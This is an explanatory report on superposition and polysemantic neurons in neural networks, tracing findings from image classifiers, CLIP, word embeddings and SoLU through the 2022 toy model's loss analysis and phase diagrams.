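# Polysemantic neurons and toy models of superposition: what carried over to large networks

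## Neurons, features and directions

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers would like to interpret a network one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. In 2022 researchers built networks small enough to observe superposition, but it is still partly unclear how much of what they saw holds in large models.

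### Layers and neurons

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another in two steps. To compute each new number, it first multiplies every old number by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors.

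The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 4,000 numbers is likewise an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A neuron is one position in the list, and so one axis of the space. Usage varies slightly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls every output of the weighted-sum step a neuron, while *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, reserves the word for units directly after a nonlinearity. The design of language models gives a good reason for the stricter usage.

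Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from the stream through weighted sums and adds its result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately. They expand the stream into a longer vector, apply a nonlinearity to every entry, and compress the result back to the stream's width. The entries of the longer vector are the transformer's neurons, and each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, after 25 MLP layers, the stream therefore has to carry the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has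 dimensions.

This design does not single out any coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the stream, and rotating the weights of every layer that reads from it or writes to it to match, changes every coordinate but leaves the model's outputs the same. The hidden activations inside an MLP layer cannot be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on where the axes are. Coordinates that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis, and it makes sense to ask what a single neuron stands for only in such a basis.

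In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, though the architecture gives no reason for this. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They then trained versions whose layers read from and wrote to the stream through fixed random rotations. The extreme values disappeared and the models performed just as well, so a transformer does not need them. The tentative explanation is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

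### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", but researchers have not yet agreed on a definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that introduced the small networks. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second, any property that people understand, is too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may have learned a chemical regularity that no chemist has named. They tentatively adopted the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply because such a network may not exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*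 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still counted the nature of features among the most significant open questions.

The working assumption about how networks represent features is more definite. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the network writes the feature as an arrow along that direction, longer when the feature is more strongly present. If features 1 and 2 have directions w₁ and w₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is

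h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂.

The classic evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The way layers compute is another reason to expect features to be directions. The next layer begins with weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

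Interpretability researchers have since loosened the assumption. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduced it to two properties: features combine by addition, and intensity corresponds to scaling. Under this definition, a feature could occupy several dimensions instead of a single line. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the assumption, that networks represent some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak version has good support, but the strong version is false for at least some models.

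The dot product measures how far two directions overlap: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For arrows of length 1 it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Apart from the bias, a layer's weighted sum is itself a dot product, between the input and a list of weights, so this is also the natural way to read a feature back. The dot product of h with w₁ is

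x₁ + (w₁·w₂)x₂.

The first term is the feature. The second is interference, a false signal that feature 2 causes in the readout of feature 1. The interference is zero for every input only if the two directions are perpendicular.

### Two features, then three

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons plausibly has a single meaning, cutlery, while one that responds to dice and poetry does not. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses these examples and says that the line between related and unrelated features is subjective for now.

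A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, leaving its nonlinearity aside, with feature 1 along the first axis, (1, 0), and feature 2 along the second, (0, 1). Each neuron then tracks one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each feature affects both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still perpendicular, however, and no information is lost. If feature 1 has strength 3 and feature 2 has strength 1, the neurons' activations are 1.41 and 2.83, but the dot products with the two feature directions are exactly 3 and 1. The layer holds two features in two dimensions, and nothing is in superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that polysemantic responses are a property of the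 coordinate system, whereas the overlaps between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

Now put three features into the same two neurons, at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair overlaps, with a dot product of −0.5. What comes back depends on how many features are present:

| Strengths of the three features | Dot products with the three directions | After a ReLU |
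|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is all negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. The layer can therefore store three features in two dimensions and recover each one when it appears alone, which is superposition. With two features present at equal strength, the readout identifies the right pair but at half their actual strength. With all three present at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

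Ivanitskiy and colleagues make the same point with colours, using the three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue has the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the two colours differ by equal amounts of all three components. If at most two components can be present at once, each point represents only one colour, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white.

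So superposition is useful only when features seldom occur together. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the three features is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Of the inputs that contain any of them, only about one in a hundred contains more than one. If each is present half the time, that share is 57 per cent. Many features of language are very sparse. For example, a moderately well-known person may come up less than once in a million tokens.

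Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because three features cannot each have their own neuron when there are only two. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the rotated pair shows. Studying a single neuron can establish that it is polysemantic, but establishing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

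Polysemantic coordinates need no special explanation in the residual stream, because nothing ties features to its axes. They do need one in an MLP layer, where features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can interfere with each other. One would therefore expect training to keep features on separate neurons, and superposition may explain why it often does not. How poorly neurons serve as units of analysis is again in question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed as an alternative to analyzing individual neurons.

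### Room for many directions

In this report, n is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions, so superposition means that n is greater than m. The probability that a feature is present on a given input is p; the 2022 paper uses sparsity S, which is 1 − p. A feature's importance, I, is the weight of its error in the loss.

In m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The overlap (dot product) of two random directions is a sum of m small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so its size is typically around 1/√m. At m = 10,000, a realistic width for the residual stream of a large model, that is 0.01, or about half a degree away from perpendicular. Much larger overlaps become exponentially rare as m grows, so exponentially many directions can coexist with every pair's overlap below a fixed tolerance. For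 m = 10,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, a standard estimate gives tens of billions of directions. Some overlap is unavoidable, however. The Welch bound implies that when the number of directions is far larger than m, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more.

All of this concerns pairs of directions, but a network has to read features out of sums, where the small overlaps accumulate. If k features are present at strength 1, a readout along one direction picks up roughly k stray terms of size 1/√m. These total about √(k/m) if their signs are random and k/√m if their signs all agree. With m = 10,000 and k = 100, the interference is 0.1 in the random case, which a small negative bias and a ReLU can remove. If the signs all agree, it is 1, as large as the signal.

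Ivanitskiy and colleagues turned this rough estimate into theorems for features that are either on or off. When the directions are spread as evenly as possible, a ReLU readout correctly identifies every combination of up to about √m active features. For random combinations, it succeeds with high probability for up to on the order of m/log n active features, which is far more. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination needs a width that grows nearly as k², whereas sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of features that would account for the activation vector, works with a width roughly proportional to k. A network's next layer computes only a weighted sum and a nonlinearity, so an outside analyst who runs such a search might recover features that the network itself could not use in one step.

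Training may not find an arrangement of features even if that arrangement is readable. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a choice between two uses of the same space. A layer can represent a few features that combine freely, or many more that rarely combine and need a nonlinearity to retrieve them. The 2022 toy model, a small network with known features, was built to determine which of these training produces.

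### A list of all features

Much of the interest in superposition comes from safety. Developers want some assurance that a model will not deceive or manipulate its users, and ordinary testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. Elhage and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a complete list of a model's features would be a powerful tool, because one could check it for unwanted features, including kinds that nobody had anticipated. In a network with monosemantic neurons, the list of neurons would be enough. With superposition, it is not. Finding one direction, removing it and looking for the next does not work either, because removing a direction also removes part of every other feature that overlaps it.

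The same paper concedes that hoping to find no "deception" feature is probably a mistake. A model that represents the world must also represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel. A more useful finding would be that such features play no part in particular computations.

Finding all of a model's features is harder. By July 2024 Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder that identified 13 million features in one of its Claude models. Some of them corresponded to neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model also had information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and there must be at least a hundred times as many features for these. Olah suspected that a large share of a model's features may be too rare for the method ever to find.

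## Neurons that respond to unrelated things: findings up to 2022

Researchers first studied polysemantic neurons in image classifiers, where a picture can show what a neuron responds to. By mid-2022 they had found many in language models too. Superposition had become the usual explanation, though the evidence was indirect.

### What activates a neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. These are real inputs, but a photograph contains many things, and it may not be clear which of them the neuron responds to. The top images can also leave out things that activate the neuron less strongly. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described a neuron whose top nine images all showed human faces, but which also responded to the faces of a cat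 and a lion.

Feature visualization instead constructs an image, starting from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Features appear in the final image because they raised the activation, so the method separates what causes the neuron to activate from what merely occurs alongside those causes.

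Maximizing a neuron's activation without other constraints mostly produces a noisy image that looks like nothing in particular. Researchers therefore look for the image x that maximizes a(x) − R(x), where a is the activation and R is a penalty for unnatural features, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but make it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*.

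### Several facets or several meanings

An image optimized to activate a neuron may show only one of the things the neuron responds to, or an incoherent blend of them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) addressed this problem in a variant of AlexNet, an early eight-layer image classifier with one output neuron for each of 1,000 classes. The network's "grocery store" neuron, for example, has to respond to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park.

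For each class, they grouped about 1,300 training images into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started the optimization from that average instead of noise. For the grocery store neuron, this gave separate pictures of produce, a cashier and a shopfront.

An output neuron has several facets because its label covers them all, but hidden neurons have no labels, so it is less obvious why they should have any. Nguyen and colleagues found no noticeable facets in the first two layers, and facets that became increasingly different from the third layer on. In the sixth and seventh layers, many neurons seemed to blend different objects. One visualization looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver, but the neuron's top 15 images also included whales and sharks, so it may respond to anything underwater. Two other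 visualization methods did not settle whether such neurons were real mixtures or whether the clustering had failed to separate the images.

The underwater neuron illustrates a distinction that researchers later made explicit. A multifaceted neuron responds to several distinct cases, but it is polysemantic only if those cases are unrelated.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a clearer example of a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, another image classifier. They optimized several images at once, with an added reward for differences between them. For one neuron, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

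The optimization produced a complete cat's head, including whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. This is good evidence that the neuron has two separate triggers, because whiskers would not have helped to activate a detector of round, shiny spots, which might respond to both headlights and a cat's eyes. The inference depends on a human judgement that cats and cars have nothing else in common.

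Mixtures like this raise the question of whether neurons are any more meaningful than other directions in activation space, and earlier studies reached different answers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. This makes neurons in an image model somewhat more meaningful than random directions, even if some neurons are mixtures.

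### A car detector among dog neurons

After thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that most were understandable. Their most thorough case was a family of curve detectors, for which they gave seven kinds of evidence. For example, they set the weights by hand and largely reproduced the detectors' behaviour.

Polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle to understanding circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

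One circuit suggested where such neurons come from. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. Its outgoing weights spread its signal over several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car detector.

Olah and colleagues considered it important that the network had a clean car neuron before the next layer mixed its signal with others. If the network had never separated cars from dogs, mixed neurons would have been hard to avoid. The researchers named this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still be used to determine which of the two is present.

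The weights show the car signal entering the dog neurons. The explanation also requires later neurons to recover that signal, but *Zoom In* gives no evidence that they do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata withdrew the original interpretation, arguing that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons.

### Fifty neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Many neurons on its vision side respond to a subject in any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider", which are all plainly related.

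In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the team judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6 per cent not yet interpretable. The sample was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64 to 88 per cent.

What a neuron seems to represent can also depend on how strongly it is active. For one neuron associated with part of Africa, the team labelled more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common but would be missed by looking only at the top images, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of people in the picture.

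The concepts that a polysemantic neuron in CLIP responded to were often suspiciously linked. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined" because the concepts overlap superficially, here in spelling, but otherwise differ. They suggested that such a neuron might be left over from early training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or that sharing a neuron might make it easier to pack concepts together. They had not ruled out coincidence. If the first suggestion is right, some polysemantic neurons result from the history of training rather than a shortage of neurons.

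### Word senses as a weighted sum

The term "superposition" had already appeared in research on word embeddings. These give each word a single vector, even if the word has several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses would have if each were a separate word:

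v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie, clothing) + α₂v(tie, drawn match) + α₃v(tie, physical act) + …

In their theory, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so a sense that accounts for three quarters of them has a weight of 0.75.

They tested this with invented words whose senses they knew. They chose pairs of ordinary words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. They then measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between this vector and the weighted sum of the two original words' vectors. The similarity was about 0.9 with ten pairs. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7, which is high in 300 dimensions.

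Real words are harder, because one can split a vector into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice with sparse coding, which searches for a fixed set of directions such that every word vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. About 2,000 directions, with at most five per word, worked best. With far fewer directions than words, many words have to share each direction, so the one for clothing must fit "trousers" and "blouse" as well as "tie". The method linked "tie" to clothing, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wires and, mistakenly, opera singers.

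They also tested the method on 200 ambiguous words, each with 20 candidate senses, only some of which belonged to the word. When it picked four candidates per word, 65 per cent of its picks were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses, roughly matching non-native English speakers.

2,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 300 dimensions, so this was already a case of recovering overlapping directions from trained vectors. It does not carry over directly to the layers of a network, because a word's vector contains all its senses wherever the word occurs, while a layer's activations change with the input and ideally contain only the features present. Word embeddings also have no privileged basis, so they could not explain why neurons are polysemantic.

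### An activation function for cleaner neurons

Polysemantic neurons seemed especially common in the MLP layers of transformers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported that they had made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort. They changed the nonlinearity to try to train models with neurons that were easier to interpret.

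Transformers commonly used GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. The replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax takes the exponential of every entry and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. SoLU multiplies each entry by the corresponding number. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so large entries suppress small ones. SoLU also shrinks features spread across several neurons more than features that have a neuron to themselves. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter as long.

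SoLU on its own made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as standard ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed this loss in performance. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed average and spread. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like standard models between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger.

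Some of the researchers rated 660 neurons for interpretability without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons marked interpretable rose from about 35 per cent with the standard nonlinearity to about 60 per cent with SoLU. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. The team did not know why the increase was smaller, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize.

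Some of the cleaner neurons were quite specific. Three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another responded to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, the researchers could also check an interpretation against the neuron's effect on the output. A neuron that responded to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, made more such strings likelier and common English words less likely.

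### What the LayerNorm let through

Elhage and colleagues soon suspected that part of the improvement was an illusion. They had been interpreting the activations before the LayerNorm, where features spread over many neurons are small and easy to overlook. SoLU shrinks the whole vector when its features are spread out this way, but the LayerNorm cancels any overall rescaling, so it enlarges the vector again before the next layer receives it. The softmax denominator, which does the shrinking, therefore has no effect on the model's output.

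One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they matched this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he did not sort the examples blind, but the result fits the suspicion that features in superposition were still passing through.

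The rating method could not detect this, because it used only strong activations. The team later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about it, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

They nevertheless counted the LayerNorm result as circumstantial evidence for superposition. Performance fell when the nonlinearity suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them, as expected if performance depended on those features. But they had originally added the LayerNorm because they thought it might fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. These effects could explain at least some of the recovery without any superposition.

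### The hypothesis before the toy model

By June 2022, the superposition hypothesis held that a layer can store more features than it has neurons. It also held that especially important features may get their own neurons, while most have to share, because the benefit of extra features outweighs the interference. In effect, a small network would approximate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

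Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers treated superposition as the default explanation with little evidence, because it seemed more plausible than the alternatives. One alternative is that a neuron that appears to have several meanings has a single one that people fail to recognize. Another is that features are perpendicular to one another but, by chance, don't line up with individual neurons.

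Deciding between these explanations in a large model would require knowing its true features and their directions, which nobody did. Researchers inferred the features from the same neurons they wanted to explain, so a mistake about the features could look like evidence about how the network stores them. Arora and colleagues' experiment with invented words was the closest to a test with known answers, but it covered only word vectors.

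In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network. To provide one, they generated artificial data with features they had chosen and trained networks small enough that they could inspect the direction of every feature.

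## The 2022 toy model and why features come to share dimensions

The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* is trained to compress a list of n numbers, each the strength of one feature, into a shorter list of m numbers and then rebuild the original. Elhage and colleagues treated the original list as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The experiment therefore measures how much of the information in a large layer a smaller one can store.

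### The data, the network and the loss

Elhage and colleagues built three assumptions about real features into their artificial data: most features are rare, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. On each input, a feature is absent (strength 0) with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and all have the same p.

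The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the direction of feature i, written wᵢ, so h is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … from the first section. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, which means that the second step takes the dot product of h with every feature direction. The network then adds a bias to each result and applies a ReLU. For a single feature, the output is

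x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + interference + bᵢ),

where |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ and the interference is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance and added up over all features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The network uses the same weights to write features and to read them, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The explainer *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* adds that Wᵀ would be exactly the right readout if the feature directions were perpendicular and had length 1, so it should be roughly right if they are nearly perpendicular.

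The first model applies no nonlinearity to h, so its hidden layer has no privileged basis, much like a transformer's residual stream. It can therefore demonstrate superposition but not polysemantic neurons. To study those, Elhage and colleagues later added a nonlinearity to the hidden layer.

### From common features to rare ones

The first runs had 20 features and 5 dimensions (n = 20, m = 5). Importance fell by 30 per cent from each feature to the next, so the last feature mattered about a thousandth as much as the first. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, without the ReLU.

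"Toy Models of Superposition" measures two quantities for each feature. The first is the length of the feature's direction, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it does not. The second is the sum of the squared overlaps of all other features with that direction. This sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself, and a value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself.

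The linear network gave each of the five most important features its own perpendicular direction and dropped the other fifteen, however rare the features were. This resembles principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which data vary most. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present (p = 1). Its biases were zero for the five features it kept. For each of the others, the bias was the feature's average value, which is the best guess for a feature the network has not stored.

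As p fell and features became rarer, the ReLU network began to represent more than five features. The less important ones shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own. When features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions, some overlaps were positive, and many biases became negative. Larger runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions, in which importance fell by 10 per cent from each feature to the next, gave essentially the same results.

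An even smaller network, with five features in two dimensions, is the simplest example of this sequence. At p = 1 it kept two features. At p = 0.2 it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at p = 0.1 it kept all five, spread around a circle.

This was the unambiguous demonstration that had been missing. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

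### Why a linear network gains nothing

The linear network's loss has a simple form, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum runs over features and falls as the network represents more of them, an effect Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. The second sum runs over pairs of different features and penalizes interference. It grows whenever the directions of two features overlap, positively or negatively.

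In the smallest case, two equally important features share one dimension, and their directions are just two numbers, a and c. The loss then simplifies to

L ~ 1 + (1 − a² − c²)².

This is never less than 1, the loss from keeping one feature (a = 1, c = 0) and dropping the other. The opposed pair (a = 1, c = −1) represents both features fully, but its loss is 2 because representing the second feature removes 1 from the loss and the interference adds 2.

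Reading the features with a separate set of weights does not help either. Shi and colleagues show that, in general, for n independent features of equal variance, no linear readout from m dimensions has a smaller error than dropping n − m of the features. This result depends on independence, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can help even a linear network when features are correlated.

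### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are present at once, so Elhage and colleagues split the loss by that number. When features are rare, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single feature. With 20 features and p = 0.01, for example, about 17 per cent of inputs contain exactly one feature and fewer than 2 per cent contain more than one. An input with no features adds to the loss only if some bias is positive.

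If exactly one feature is present, at strength 1, the loss terms become

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The two sums are still feature benefit and interference, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. The ReLU removes negative interference, as it did for the three directions at 120 degrees, so a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is present. This explains why the first features to share a dimension pointed in opposite directions.

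A negative bias extends the same benefit to small positive overlaps. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Training could give both a squared length of 1.25 and a bias of −0.25. When one feature is present at full strength, its output is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, and the other's is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so both are exact. But the bias makes weaker features come out too low. A feature at strength 0.5 has an output of about 0.38, and one at strength 0.2 has an output of 0.

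Shi and colleagues compared the linear and ReLU readouts using two features that are either on or off and share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained, where p is the probability that each feature is on. This fraction is about 5 per cent at p = 0.05 and shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

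### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one dimension, we can calculate exactly when sharing the dimension lowers the loss. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and there is no bias. W is a pair of numbers, and Elhage and colleagues compared three natural choices for it.

The first is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The network outputs 0 for the second feature, so the squared error is x₂². A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, and the feature is present with probability p, so the expected loss is Ip/3. The reverse choice, W = [0, 1], drops the first feature and has an expected loss of p/3.

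The third choice is the opposed pair, W = [1, −1]. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exact. If both are present, the output for the stronger feature is reduced by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker feature is 0. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4.

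The error on each feature is therefore the smaller of the two strengths. The smaller of two independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature appears, so its cost is proportional to p. Sharing causes an error only when both features appear, so its cost is proportional to p². Setting the costs against each other, the opposed pair is the best of the three when

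p < 2·min(I, 1)/(1 + I).

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first (I = 0.1), the threshold is about 0.18. The costs on either side of it are:

| Choice | Cost at p = 0.5 | Cost at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | 0.017 | 0.0017 |
| Drop the first feature | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Opposed pair | 0.046 | 0.0005 |

Sharing produces almost three times as much loss as dropping the second feature at p = 0.5, but only about a quarter as much at p = 0.05. The change comes entirely from how often the features appear, since the network and the features' importance are the same in both cases.

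### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues plotted the best choice for every combination of p and I, and called the result a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The axes cover I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01.

When features are common, there are two regions, which meet at I = 1. In each, the network gives its only dimension to the more important feature and drops the other. As features become rarer, a third region, where the two features share the dimension, opens at I = 1 and widens quickly. At p = 0.18, it covers the whole plotted range of importance, because dropping a feature is no longer worthwhile even when the other is ten times as important.

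At a border, the best of the three choices changes abruptly, for example from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there, but its slope jumps, which physicists would call a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues used "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous change, although the strict physical meaning requires the limit of an infinitely large system.

They also trained ten networks at each point of the diagram, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The trained networks showed the same three regions, though the borders were blurred near the point where all three meet.

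"Toy Models of Superposition" repeats the exercise with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance of the third. The loss formulas above still apply. If the third feature matters less than the others, the network either drops it or pairs it with one of them, with the same threshold as before. If it matters more, the loss is lowest when the other two are paired and the third has its own dimension. The paper does not include an arrangement in which all three features overlap, so this diagram too compares only selected solutions.

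### A solution in which the weights align

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the expected loss of the bias-free two-feature network for all possible weights. He found another solution, with both weights of the same sign. When the features are equally important, both weights are 1/√2. The hidden value is then (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and both outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two strengths. The network no longer distinguishes the features, and McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

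Each output is wrong by half the difference between the strengths, so the total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Its expected value is

p/3 − p²/4.

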